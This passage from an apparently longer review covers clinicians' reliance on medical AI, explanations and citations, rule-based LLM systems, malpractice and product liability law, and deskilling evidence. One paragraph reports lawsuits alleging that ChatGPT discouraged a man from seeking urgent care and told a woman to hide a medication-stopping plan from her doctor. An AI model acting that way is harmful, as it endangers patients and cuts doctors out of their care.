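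*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians use an AI model's advice. The study gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, which they diagnosed correctly 73% of the time without help. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia on the basis of age, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and 9.1 points with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlighted areas should have alerted clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image, but most did not act on this clue.

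Written explanations from LLMs are easier to follow than highlighted X-rays, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with an LLM's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Doctors answering medical questions would probably have more knowledge to test the explanations against than these participants did.

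Explanations helped radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2025), for which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments of cases with images. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument for the model's diagnosis were 12.2% more accurate than those with no LLM, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone. A list of alternative diagnoses helped less. The researchers concluded that the steps helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. This is the best recent support for what the Stanford group believed in the 1970s, though part of the gain may have come from radiologists accepting correct advice more readily. The result also makes Wallis and Shortliffe's idea of fitting explanations to the user's expertise look sensible, since specialists may be able to use an argument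 that would only reassure a layperson.

Sources may be a better safeguard than reasoning, because a reader can check them without knowing anything about the model. But they help only if they support the claim. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that between 50% and 90% of LLMs' answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited. When OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. The reference for Rule 280 had the same weakness. In both cases a doctor can discover the problem only by opening the article, and few have time to do that for every answer.

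### Joining LLMs to written rules

Some developers now combine an LLM with rules that a person can read, so that people can inspect the decision itself. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for patients newly diagnosed with cancer. It checks which tests they still need before their first visit to a cancer specialist. Most of the paper's authors work for Color Health, the company that built the system.

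The system uses an LLM to convert published cancer guidelines into lists of possible recommendations, the facts on which each recommendation depends, and logical formulas connecting them. Medical experts then review the results. For a particular patient, an LLM reads the medical record and answers a question about each fact with "yes", "no" or "unknown", citing the sentences it relied on. Ordinary software then applies the formulas, so the same answers always produce the same recommendations. In the gallbladder system described earlier, by contrast, the written thresholds were only part of the LLM's prompt.

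A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation can look at the formula, as with MYCIN, and also at the sentences behind each answer. If the LLM has misread a date, a weakness Al-Dajani and colleagues acknowledge, the doctor corrects that answer and the software recalculates the rest. A hospital can add rules that take priority over national ones. Experts can change a single rule when a guideline changes, which is useful because the main US set of cancer guidelines had more than 200 updates in one year. The team reported accuracy above 95% on records of breast and colon cancer patients at a large academic centre.

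This arrangement spares doctors the typing that MYCIN required, because the LLM takes the facts from the record. The main risk is now that the LLM misreads the record, rather than that the rules are wrong. If it wrongly answers "no" to a question, the recommendation can be wrong even when the formula is sound. The cited sentences help doctors catch such errors, but they help less when the LLM has missed the relevant sentence. The system also uses an LLM to write a readable summary of why it recommends each test. Swartout's warning about stored explanations applies to this summary, because it is separate from the formula and could misdescribe it. Doctors should therefore treat the formula and the cited sentences as the explanation.

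Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, go further and have an LLM write the rules. Their method gives the model statistical summaries of patient data and medical background written by an LLM. The model drafts a short program of explicit conditions, such as age over 65 combined with low blood pressure, then revises it in small steps after seeing its errors. The method saves each valid version, so a reviewer can see what changed. On several medical datasets, the resulting programs predicted about as well as leading black-box methods, and did especially well when there were few patients or the outcome was rare.

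If one of these programs used race, a reviewer could see it, delete it and measure the effect. A stand-in for race, such as the patient's postcode, would be harder to recognise. The reviewer would also have less to go on than a reader of rule 280 did, because the medical background came from an LLM and not from a named specialist such as Yu. A doctor can read the conditions, but one who wants to know why a threshold is 65 and not 60 faces the same problem Clancey had with tetracycline, and may have nobody to ask.

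## Legal liability when the advice is wrong

A doctor who follows wrong advice, or rejects correct advice, can injure a patient, and the patient can sue. From 1981 on, American lawyers tried to work out who would have to pay if the advice had come from a computer program. The two main bodies of law they could draw on were negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the patient must prove that the defendant was careless. Courts judge a doctor against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor would do in the same situation. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker took every precaution. Strict liability covers products but not services, so the lawyers first asked whether a medical program was a product or a service.

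### Product or service?

In one of the earliest articles on the question, published in 1981, Vincent Brannigan and Ruth Dayhoff expected courts to treat medical programs as products. As Mortimer (1989) recounts in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, they compared such programs to navigational charts, which turn raw data into a form a professional can use. A navigator must be able to rely on the chart but still has to steer. Similarly, a doctor may rely on a program that flags abnormal test results, but must notice if a patient has an unusual susceptibility that the program doesn't check for. Brannigan and Dayhoff wanted strict liability to begin as soon as anyone used a program on patients, so that nobody would put an unfinished one into service. They also thought that a hospital could count as the maker of a program it had built itself.

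In a 1986 article that Mortimer quotes at length, Gill gave more weight to the opposite view. Gill wrote that one of the more persuasive arguments for calling an expert system a service was that "these programs practice medicine". A patient whose doctor consults a program never owns or sees it, and receives only the doctor's judgment. Gill placed expert systems in a grey area where product and service merge.

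Mortimer tried to settle the matter with four criteria:

- *Tangibility.* A program comes on a disk, but the disk is worth little without the ideas recorded on it.
- *Ownership.* People can own products. The doctor or hospital owns the program, though, and the injured patient does not.
- *Repair.* Nobody can go back and adjust a service already performed, whereas programmers can correct a program, as a mechanic can repair a machine.
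- *Distribution.* A program written for one hospital is like a tailored suit, and its maker provides a service. A program sold in identical copies is like a suit off the rack.

Mortimer gave most weight to how a program is distributed, and concluded that the makers of mass-produced programs such as MYCIN and INTERNIST should be strictly liable for manufacturing defects. The maker profits from the sale, knows more about the risks than any doctor or patient, and, unlike a programmer with a single customer, can spread the cost of injuries by adding insurance to the price.

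Mortimer acknowledged several objections. Insurance may be unavailable, or so expensive that only large companies can afford it, and useful programs might never reach the market. It is also odd to hold a program that practises medicine to a higher standard than a doctor, who is liable only for negligence.

These criteria don't clearly classify today's general assistants as products or services. Nobody buys a copy of ChatGPT, and its maker keeps changing it. Mortimer considered the national computer network for matching donated organs a service for similar reasons, since hospitals paid to use it and its data changed constantly. But a general assistant reaches millions of people in much the same form, and mass distribution was Mortimer's main reason for strict liability.

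In *Expert System Liability*, a 1987 message to an online discussion list, the California lawyer George Cole (1987) predicted that a plaintiff's lawyer would sue everyone involved because it was legally unclear who was liable. That included the company, the specialists who supplied the knowledge and the engineers who turned it into rules. Cole expected problems in the handoff between specialists and engineers. If a program lacks a rule it needs, the specialist may have thought the engineer would notice, and the engineer may have thought the specialist had mentioned everything. The full article, *Tort Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, appeared in the Computer/Law Journal (1990). Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems*, likewise warned that specialists, engineers and users could all be liable.

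Cole also pointed to a rule that applies without a choice between product and service. Under a widely cited summary of American law, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business may be liable to those who justifiably rely on it. In 1973 a federal court applied the rule to a data-processing firm whose miscalculation had left a school underinsured when it burned down. That rule covers financial loss, but a related rule covers false information that leads to physical injury.

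### Proving that a program was defective

Mortimer's proposal for strict liability applied mainly to manufacturing defects, in which a product differs from its maker's design. If MYCIN's specialists had set a certainty factor at 0.4 and a typist had entered 0.8, a patient could have pointed to the difference. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, and the patient must usually show that a reasonable alternative was available. Courts then weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

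Mortimer, following Brannigan and Dayhoff, thought it nearly impossible to tell conscious choices from accidents in a program. A court would find it hard to determine, for example, whether MYCIN's builders had deliberately let it rule out steroids without asking the doctor or had overlooked the problem.

Proving negligence would be harder still, because the patient might have to find the exact mistake in the code and show who made it. Courts sometimes spare plaintiffs this task when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. Mortimer doubted that this exception would work against programmers, since complicated programs contain errors even when everyone has been careful.

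Proof is even harder with an LLM. There is no written rule to compare its answer with, so manufacturing defects in Mortimer's sense would be rare. A patient would have to argue that the developer should have designed, trained or tested the model differently. The patient could put the same question to the model repeatedly, or to competing models, to show that a safer answer was achievable. But developers replace models often, and the version that gave the advice may no longer be available by the time of trial.

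In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed avoiding these questions. His *Liability for Distributed AI* contrasts expert systems with later programs whose behaviour nobody could fully predict. It recommends an insurance registry that would pay for injuries without proof that a particular program was the legal cause.

### The doctor between the maker and the patient

Software makers could borrow a defence that drug companies already had. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1966, in a case about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, and decides whether to prescribe it. If the company warned the doctor properly and the doctor ignored the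 warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

The doctrine concerns only warnings, but a similar argument could defeat claims about defects. Mortimer noted that a program's mistake injures someone only when a doctor fails to recognise it and acts on it. A court might therefore find that the doctor's judgment broke the chain of causation between the program and the injury. Mortimer's example was COMET, a British expert system on whether patients had validly consented to treatment. Its opening screen stated that the user was responsible for the decision.

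Courts have usually not held doctors strictly liable for faulty equipment. In a New Jersey case from the 1960s, a hypodermic needle broke off in a dental patient's jaw. The court ruled that the dentist, who could not have discovered the flaw, was not strictly liable. If courts treated doctors who use programs in the same way, a doctor would be liable only for carelessness, such as following a program's advice without thinking or buying it without finding out what colleagues thought of it. Mortimer favoured holding the maker strictly liable and the doctor liable only for negligence.

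The learned intermediary doctrine rests on the assumption that the warning is useful. A drug label can list particular side effects and the patients most at risk. Mortimer observed that a warning about undiscovered programming errors must stay vague, although the maker should at least explain how to use the program safely. A notice that an LLM "can make mistakes" doesn't help a doctor decide whether a particular answer is wrong. Makers could do better by publishing error rates by task and type of patient, as drug companies publish trial results.

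The learned intermediary doctrine also requires a doctor between the company and the patient. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court refused to apply it to a contraceptive whose maker had advertised directly to women. A company whose assistant gives medical advice to the public has an even weaker claim to the doctrine's protection, because there may be no doctor involved.

### A duty to consult the computer

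Some lawyers predicted that doctors would instead be liable for failing to use a computer. Bigelow (1977) noted that writers had suggested a legal duty to use computers in some high-risk situations, though no court had explicitly recognised one. Averill (1984), in *Computers in the Courtroom*, argued that courts might require doctors to consult diagnostic computers once they were ready for clinical use.

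The best-known precedent is a 1932 federal appeals court ruling on two tugs that lost their barges in a storm off the coast of New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have brought warnings of the weather. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners liable because the equipment was cheap and the danger obvious. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that an entire industry might be slow to adopt new devices. By the late 1980s, medical lawyers were applying the same reasoning to computers, arguing that a doctor could be negligent for not using one that was easily available and made patients safer, even if most colleagues did not use it either.

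Mortimer thought it conceivable that doctors could be held liable for not consulting an expert system, since these systems might become more reliable than human judgment. INTERNIST, for example, could give the doctor a checklist of diagnoses so that none was overlooked. Under such a rule, a doctor who missed tuberculous meningitis, as several of the human prescribers did in MYCIN's 1979 trial, might have to explain why they had not checked with a program.

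Averill proposed that if a doctor used a diagnostic computer and the patient was still harmed, the court should admit the computer's diagnosis as expert opinion. This would reward doctors for consulting the computer. The patient could call other experts or challenge the program's reliability, and the jury would decide how much weight to give the diagnosis. The proposal would be awkward to apply to an LLM, whose answers vary and whose explanations can mislead.

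No court appears to have held a doctor negligent merely for not consulting an AI program. The prediction that one would is more plausible now than it was in 1984, because hundreds of thousands of American physicians use such tools. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, published in April 2026, discusses the possibility that AI will become part of the standard of care. Besides common use, a plaintiff would have to show that the tool would probably have given the right advice and that the doctor would have followed it. Doctors in the 1980 Stanford survey firmly rejected letting programs set the standard for acceptable practice, and many doctors would probably still testify against it.

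### One patient, eight outcomes

Suppose a patient has a serious infection that doctors usually treat with drug A, so A is the standard of care. A few patients need drug B instead. One of the drugs will cure this patient, and the other will cause permanent injuries. A program recommends one, and the doctor decides which to give.

| Advice | Compared with the standard of care | Doctor | Result | Who is exposed |
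|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees (A) | Follows | Cured by A | Nobody |
| Right | Agrees (A) | Rejects | Injured after B | The doctor, heavily |
| Right | Disagrees (B) | Follows | Cured by B | Nobody |
| Right | Disagrees (B) | Rejects | Injured after A | The doctor, slightly; more if courts recognise a duty to use AI |
| Wrong | Agrees (A) | Follows | Injured after A | The doctor, slightly; the maker in theory |
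| Wrong | Agrees (A) | Rejects | Cured by B | Nobody |
| Wrong | Disagrees (B) | Follows | Injured after B | The doctor, heavily; the maker too |
| Wrong | Disagrees (B) | Rejects | Cured by A | Nobody |

A malpractice claim requires an injury, so only four of the eight outcomes can lead to a lawsuit. Doctors who rightly overrule a program face no lawsuit, but they also gain no legal benefit.

In the two cases where drug A caused the injury, the doctor can say that any careful colleague would have prescribed it. The maker has a similar defence when its program recommended A, since it is hard to call a program defective for giving the advice most doctors would have given. Both have weaker defences when the program wrongly recommended B and the doctor agreed, because the doctor departed from the standard of care and the maker sold the program that recommended B. The maker would argue that it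 had warned the doctor to check the advice, and the doctor that the advice was misleading.

Under these rules, a doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should always prescribe A. This worried legal scholars, because a program that only confirms the usual treatment adds little. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry to a 2019 article by Price, Gerke and Cohen, which suggested that American law might discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard practice.

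In real cases, experts may disagree about the standard of care, as the experts who evaluated MYCIN did, and each side can hire one who supports its position. No one can be sure that the other drug would have worked, either. Some countries, including France and Italy, and many American states therefore allow patients to claim for a lost chance of recovery, according to *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025).

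### The lawsuits that followed

Very few reported cases have involved a program that gave a doctor medical advice, and none concerned MYCIN. In the most notorious software accidents of the 1980s, a radiation machine's faulty program gave several patients massive overdoses, killing at least two. That program controlled the beam and did not advise anyone, so no doctor had a chance to reject the dose.

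Neel Guha, who was studying law and computer science at Stanford, and a colleague looked for cases in which patients claimed that AI or other software had physically injured them. They analysed 51 cases, most of which involved defective or malfunctioning software, according to Kusterbeck, writing for the medical publisher Relias Media. Tobey explained in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) that American courts have almost universally refused to recognise "software malpractice", which would hold programmers to professional standards as doctors are. A patient can still sue a software company for ordinary negligence or a defective product.

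A case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023 is closer to the old debate. A patient died after a clinic had used a screening program for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence* describes what appears to be the same case. There, the claim against the clinic and its doctor also failed, because the plaintiff had not provided substantial evidence that the patient would have acted differently without the clinic's test. If these are the same case, the developer passed responsibility to the doctors, but neither was held liable.

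The small number of cases does not show that the advice was harmless. Hardly any doctors used such programs until recently, patients may never learn that their doctor consulted one, and many claims end in private settlements. Wei and colleagues point out that it is often simpler to show that a doctor was careless than that a complex program was defective, so patients may sue the doctor even when the program was at fault.

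### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have used hypothetical ones. Tacconelli and colleagues described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. She was harmed in all four versions, so they match the four injury outcomes in the table above. The researchers surveyed 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also surveyed 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

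| Doctor's decision | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, doctors were rated 0.42 points higher when they gave the dose the AI recommended, whether or not that dose was standard. They were rated 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose, whether or not the AI recommended it. The AI's advice therefore counted at least as much as the standard of care. Doctors who followed the AI's advice to give a nonstandard dose were rated no lower than those who rejected such advice and gave the standard dose, which is evidence against the worry about American law.

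German physicians were more lenient in general. They rated doctors who accepted the AI's advice almost identically whether the dose was standard or not.

All the average ratings were above the middle of the scale, so most participants probably thought the doctor's decision was defensible. Real jurors hear rival experts and argue with each other before they decide. The study also used a single story about cancer, and participants answered in 2023 and 2024, when fewer people had experience with AI.

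*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked mock jurors for verdicts in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a CT scan. When AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the case of a brain bleed and 78.7% in the case of lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient less often when AI had agreed with the radiologist.

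Fewer jurors blamed the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. The error rate matters because a program may flag many healthy scans. If only one flag in 20 marks a real bleed, a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, but the jury sees only the case in which dismissing it was a mistake. Without the error rate, jurors may think the radiologist ignored a reliable warning. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

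### Why following the AI can be the safer choice for a doctor

Wei and colleagues worked out how liability might affect a doctor who wants only to avoid paying damages. Suppose the AI's advice is right with probability *p*. A doctor who rejects right advice bears the full liability *L*. A doctor who follows wrong advice bears only a share *s* of it, because the maker may be responsible for the rest. The doctor pays nothing in the other two cases. The expected cost of following the advice is (1 − *p*)*sL* and the expected cost of rejecting it is *pL*, so following is cheaper whenever

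*p* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

If a doctor would bear the whole liability whether they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice, following is cheaper when the advice is more likely right than wrong. If the system's maker would pay half the liability for following wrong advice, following is cheaper when the advice has more than a one-third chance of being right. A doctor who has examined the patient and thinks the chance is 40% should then reject the advice for the patient's sake, but would save money by following it. If the doctor would bear only a tenth of the liability for following wrong advice, the threshold falls to 9%.

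The model leaves out the standard of care, assumes that every wrong choice leads to a successful claim, and ignores what doctors care about besides damages. But it reveals a problem with a popular proposal. In November 2026, according to Bettelheim's article on the liability shield, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they use as intended injure patients. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require the use of a product that causes harm. This is fair to a doctor who could not check the advice. But if the shield covered only doctors who follow AI, *s* would be close to zero, and they would have a financial reason to follow almost any advice. A better law would also protect doctors who reject advice for good reasons and record them.

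Doctors generally expect to be blamed when an AI's advice is wrong. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommended drugs. One said that "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's". In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview study about AI in psychiatry, a psychiatrist likewise expected the doctor to be at fault if a patient died by suicide after the doctor trusted the AI.

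The public seems to share this view. Bettelheim's article on mock juries cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

The physicians in Mansi and colleagues' study also worried about the records a tool would keep. Hospital software already makes them click to confirm that they have read certain drug warnings, and those clicks become part of the medical record. They did not know whether opening an AI's explanation or ticking a box to mark its advice as poor would count as evidence in the same way. One physician would give feedback only in the ordinary medical notes. Uncertainty about liability could therefore deprive developers of the reports they need to correct mistakes.

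### When the patient asks the chatbot directly

Mortimer thought liability would be much simpler for home diagnostic programs, which did not yet exist. Because nobody would be providing a professional service, Mortimer thought the maker of a mass-produced program should be strictly liable for manufacturing defects. One of Mortimer's examples was a program that tells people their symptoms are minor when they need immediate care.

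In a similar lawsuit filed in July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, claims that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Winters argues that the chatbot was practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. In another suit, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine, and that it told her to hide the plan from her doctor. Guetta (2026), in the Hebrew report *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), adds OpenAI's response that newer versions are better at recognising urgent situations. The plaintiffs have yet to prove their allegations.

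Gill argued that programs should be treated as services because they practise medicine, which would leave patients to prove negligence. Gill also thought that a home user could not sue the designer for malpractice, because they have no doctor-patient relationship. Plaintiffs such as Winters may therefore do better to argue that the chatbot is a defective product.

Plaintiffs who sue under product liability law also have to show that the advice counts as part of a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. It held that strict liability did not apply to the ideas in a book. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and remarked that faulty software might be a product too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made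 a similar distinction in a suit over a teenager's suicide. The judge let claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies for defects in its app, but did not treat the ideas the app expressed as a product. A court that followed this ruling would have to decide whether dangerous medical advice is a defect or an idea. The argument for a defect seems stronger, because a company can test and change how its assistant responds to an emergency, as it can with any other feature.

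Companies also try to limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use prohibited users from relying on its answers as a substitute for professional advice and limited the company's liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. In October 2025 OpenAI also barred people from using its services for personalised medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. Mortimer thought that disclaimers might protect a maker as warnings on cigarette packets do. But American courts are often reluctant to enforce limits on liability when a consumer product injures someone. Such terms also cannot bind a patient whose doctor consulted the chatbot, because the patient never agreed to them. A company would also find it hard to rely on a rule against medical use if it knew that many people ignored it.

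### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has answered the question that Brannigan and Dayhoff raised in 1981 with its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which counts software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, which did not mention software. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) noted that some countries might not consider software a "good".

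Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it keeps learning after release. A maker remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, which matters for assistants that change every few months.

The directive also addresses the difficulties of proof that worried Mortimer. Once a patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a licence like the one in the Alabama case would not protect it from a patient's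 claim. Its liability also does not shrink because someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm, though it could still argue that the doctor was the only cause.

The introductory text of the EU's new product liability directive states that information is not a product and gives the contents of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2021 that a newspaper did not become a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The maker of an LLM might claim that its answers are information too. This is less convincing for a program that composes a new answer to each patient's question, but no court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

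The other uncertainty is whether wrong advice makes a program unsafe. Wei and colleagues note that one could dispute whether a program that misses a lesion is defective, because the fault may lie in its performance rather than its safety. Even an accurate program makes some mistakes, and patients may not be entitled to expect perfection. A patient would have a better claim if the program failed unusually often on a certain kind of patient, or did worse than its maker had advertised.

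Europeans made little use of the old rules. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, or between one and two per country each year. High legal costs were one reason, and the new rules on evidence should reduce them somewhat. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* had warned in 2023 that some patients injured by opaque medical AI might have no remedy even with both directives.

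Claims against doctors and hospitals still depend mainly on national law. In the EU, doctors must meet a specialist standard, but none exists yet for the use of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, published in April 2026. Doctors are liable only for breaches of their own duties, not for technical faults in their devices. A patient whose doctor followed bad advice could therefore sue the system's maker over a defect and the doctor for failing to notice it, and a careful lawyer would probably do both, as Cole predicted.

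## Over-reliance and the loss of clinical skill

A doctor who follows a program's advice, whether for legal safety or because the program is usually right, gets less practice at deciding alone. Critics feared that such doctors would stop noticing the program's mistakes and eventually be unable to manage without it. Three things could go wrong, and researchers have to test for each in a different way.

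*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians wrong advice and comparing their answers with those given on the same cases without advice. A program can also mislead by omission, as when it fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too.

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability a clinician once had. Researchers measure it by testing the same clinicians without a machine's help, before they start using one and again later.

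*Never-skilling* happens when trainees fail to learn a skill because a machine did the work during their training. To detect it, researchers have to compare these trainees with others who learned without the machine, and test both groups unaided. Testing trainees only before and after training cannot detect it, because most improve anyway.

### What critics feared and builders promised

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave a reason to expect never-skilling. They argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise whole situations from long experience and seldom use rules. Juniors who learned from expert systems might think that expertise consists of rules, and so never get beyond competence.

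Doctors were less worried. Those who answered the 1980 Stanford survey thought consultation programs were unlikely to lead to "cookbook medicine". But when Adams and colleagues in de Dombal's group reported their eight-centre trial in 1986, they wrote that it would be a major disadvantage if doctors were to "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their humanity or their ability to make decisions. They believed this had not happened, since the few doctors who disliked the program ignored it and the rest seemed to use it responsibly. This was only an impression, because the trial did not retest the doctors without the computer.

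The builders replied that these programs would teach, which was one purpose of MYCIN's explanations and the only purpose of Clancey's GUIDON. Most such claims at the time came without evidence, but Adams and colleagues gave evidence when they recommended the Leeds program to inexperienced doctors as a form of postgraduate education and, above all, a stimulus to good practice.

### The Leeds trials

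The first trial took place in a surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. According to a later commentary by Hasman, it compared human and computer diagnosis in real time in 304 unselected patients with sudden abdominal pain. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported that the computer was right in 91.8% of cases and the most senior doctor to see each patient in 79.6%.

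The group's next report, in 1974, covered 552 patients and focused more on the doctors, whose diagnoses had improved markedly during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates moved back towards their earlier levels. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the doctors had benefited in the short term from constant feedback and from the discipline of collecting the data the computer needed.

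This relapse counts against the claim that the program taught the doctors something lasting, but it was not deskilling, because they did no worse than before the computer arrived. Junior doctors in British hospitals changed posts often, so some of those who treated patients after the trial may never have used the program.

The 1986 trial tested whether the results would hold in ordinary hospitals, where the doctor who first saw a patient was usually a junior doctor. Doctors filled in a standard form, and a small computer compared the patient's findings with the records of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. Between the baseline period and the test period, the accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and the number of operations that found nothing needing surgery fell from 313 to 174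 a year. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Computer, form or feedback?

In four of the eight hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups. All the groups used the form. Some also had a computer, some received regular reports on how often their diagnoses had been right, and some had both.

| What the doctors had | First diagnoses that were correct |
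|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital |

The form alone produced 11 of the 19 points that doctors gained with the form and computer together. A form can do this because it prompts a tired junior doctor to ask every relevant question, much as MYCIN always prompted its users about allergies. It also made doctors commit to a diagnosis. In the trial as a whole, the share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Blanks counted as errors, so some of the improvement came from doctors writing down a guess, but not all of it, because firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common.

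The computer added about eight points even though doctors used it less than the researchers intended. They consulted it themselves in 44.5% of the cases where they were supposed to, and a research assistant ran it in another 29.6%. Of the 76 users who answered a questionnaire, about 30% said it took too much time when they were busy.

In a review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Graham Sutton criticised the design and statistics of the abdominal pain studies and doubted that the computer deserved credit for the benefit, attributing much of it to structured data collection and some to feedback. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) reports Sutton's test of two programs on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. One program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and the other in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role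 in diagnosing abdominal pain.

The Scottish result makes it harder to believe that the Leeds doctors improved mainly by taking better advice. It does not refute the 1986 trial, because a program that is wrong more often than the doctor can still remind the doctor of something. A later study of 12,506 patients by de Dombal's group found that doctors who used the forms and a computer teaching package did at least as well as those who used the forms and received the computer's opinion on each patient. This suggests that doctors could learn much of what the computer had to offer and then work without it, as the builders had promised.

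These studies remain the best evidence that a diagnostic program can improve doctors' own work. They also show that the improvement came from requiring doctors to examine the patient, record the findings and usually form their own opinion. A general assistant that returns a finished diagnosis from a two-line description does not require these steps.

### Wrong readings on electrocardiograms

Since the 1980s, many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, have printed an interpretation on the recording. In 2003 Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published an experiment on what happens when that interpretation is wrong. Cardiologists first established the correct findings for a set of ECGs. Residents who were not heart specialists then read them with and without the computer's interpretation.

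Seeing the computer's reading raised the residents' accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1% when the reading was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, a drop that could have been chance. The effect was clearer in how often they made the same mistake as the computer, which was 34.6% of the time when they had not seen its wrong reading and 67.7% when they had.

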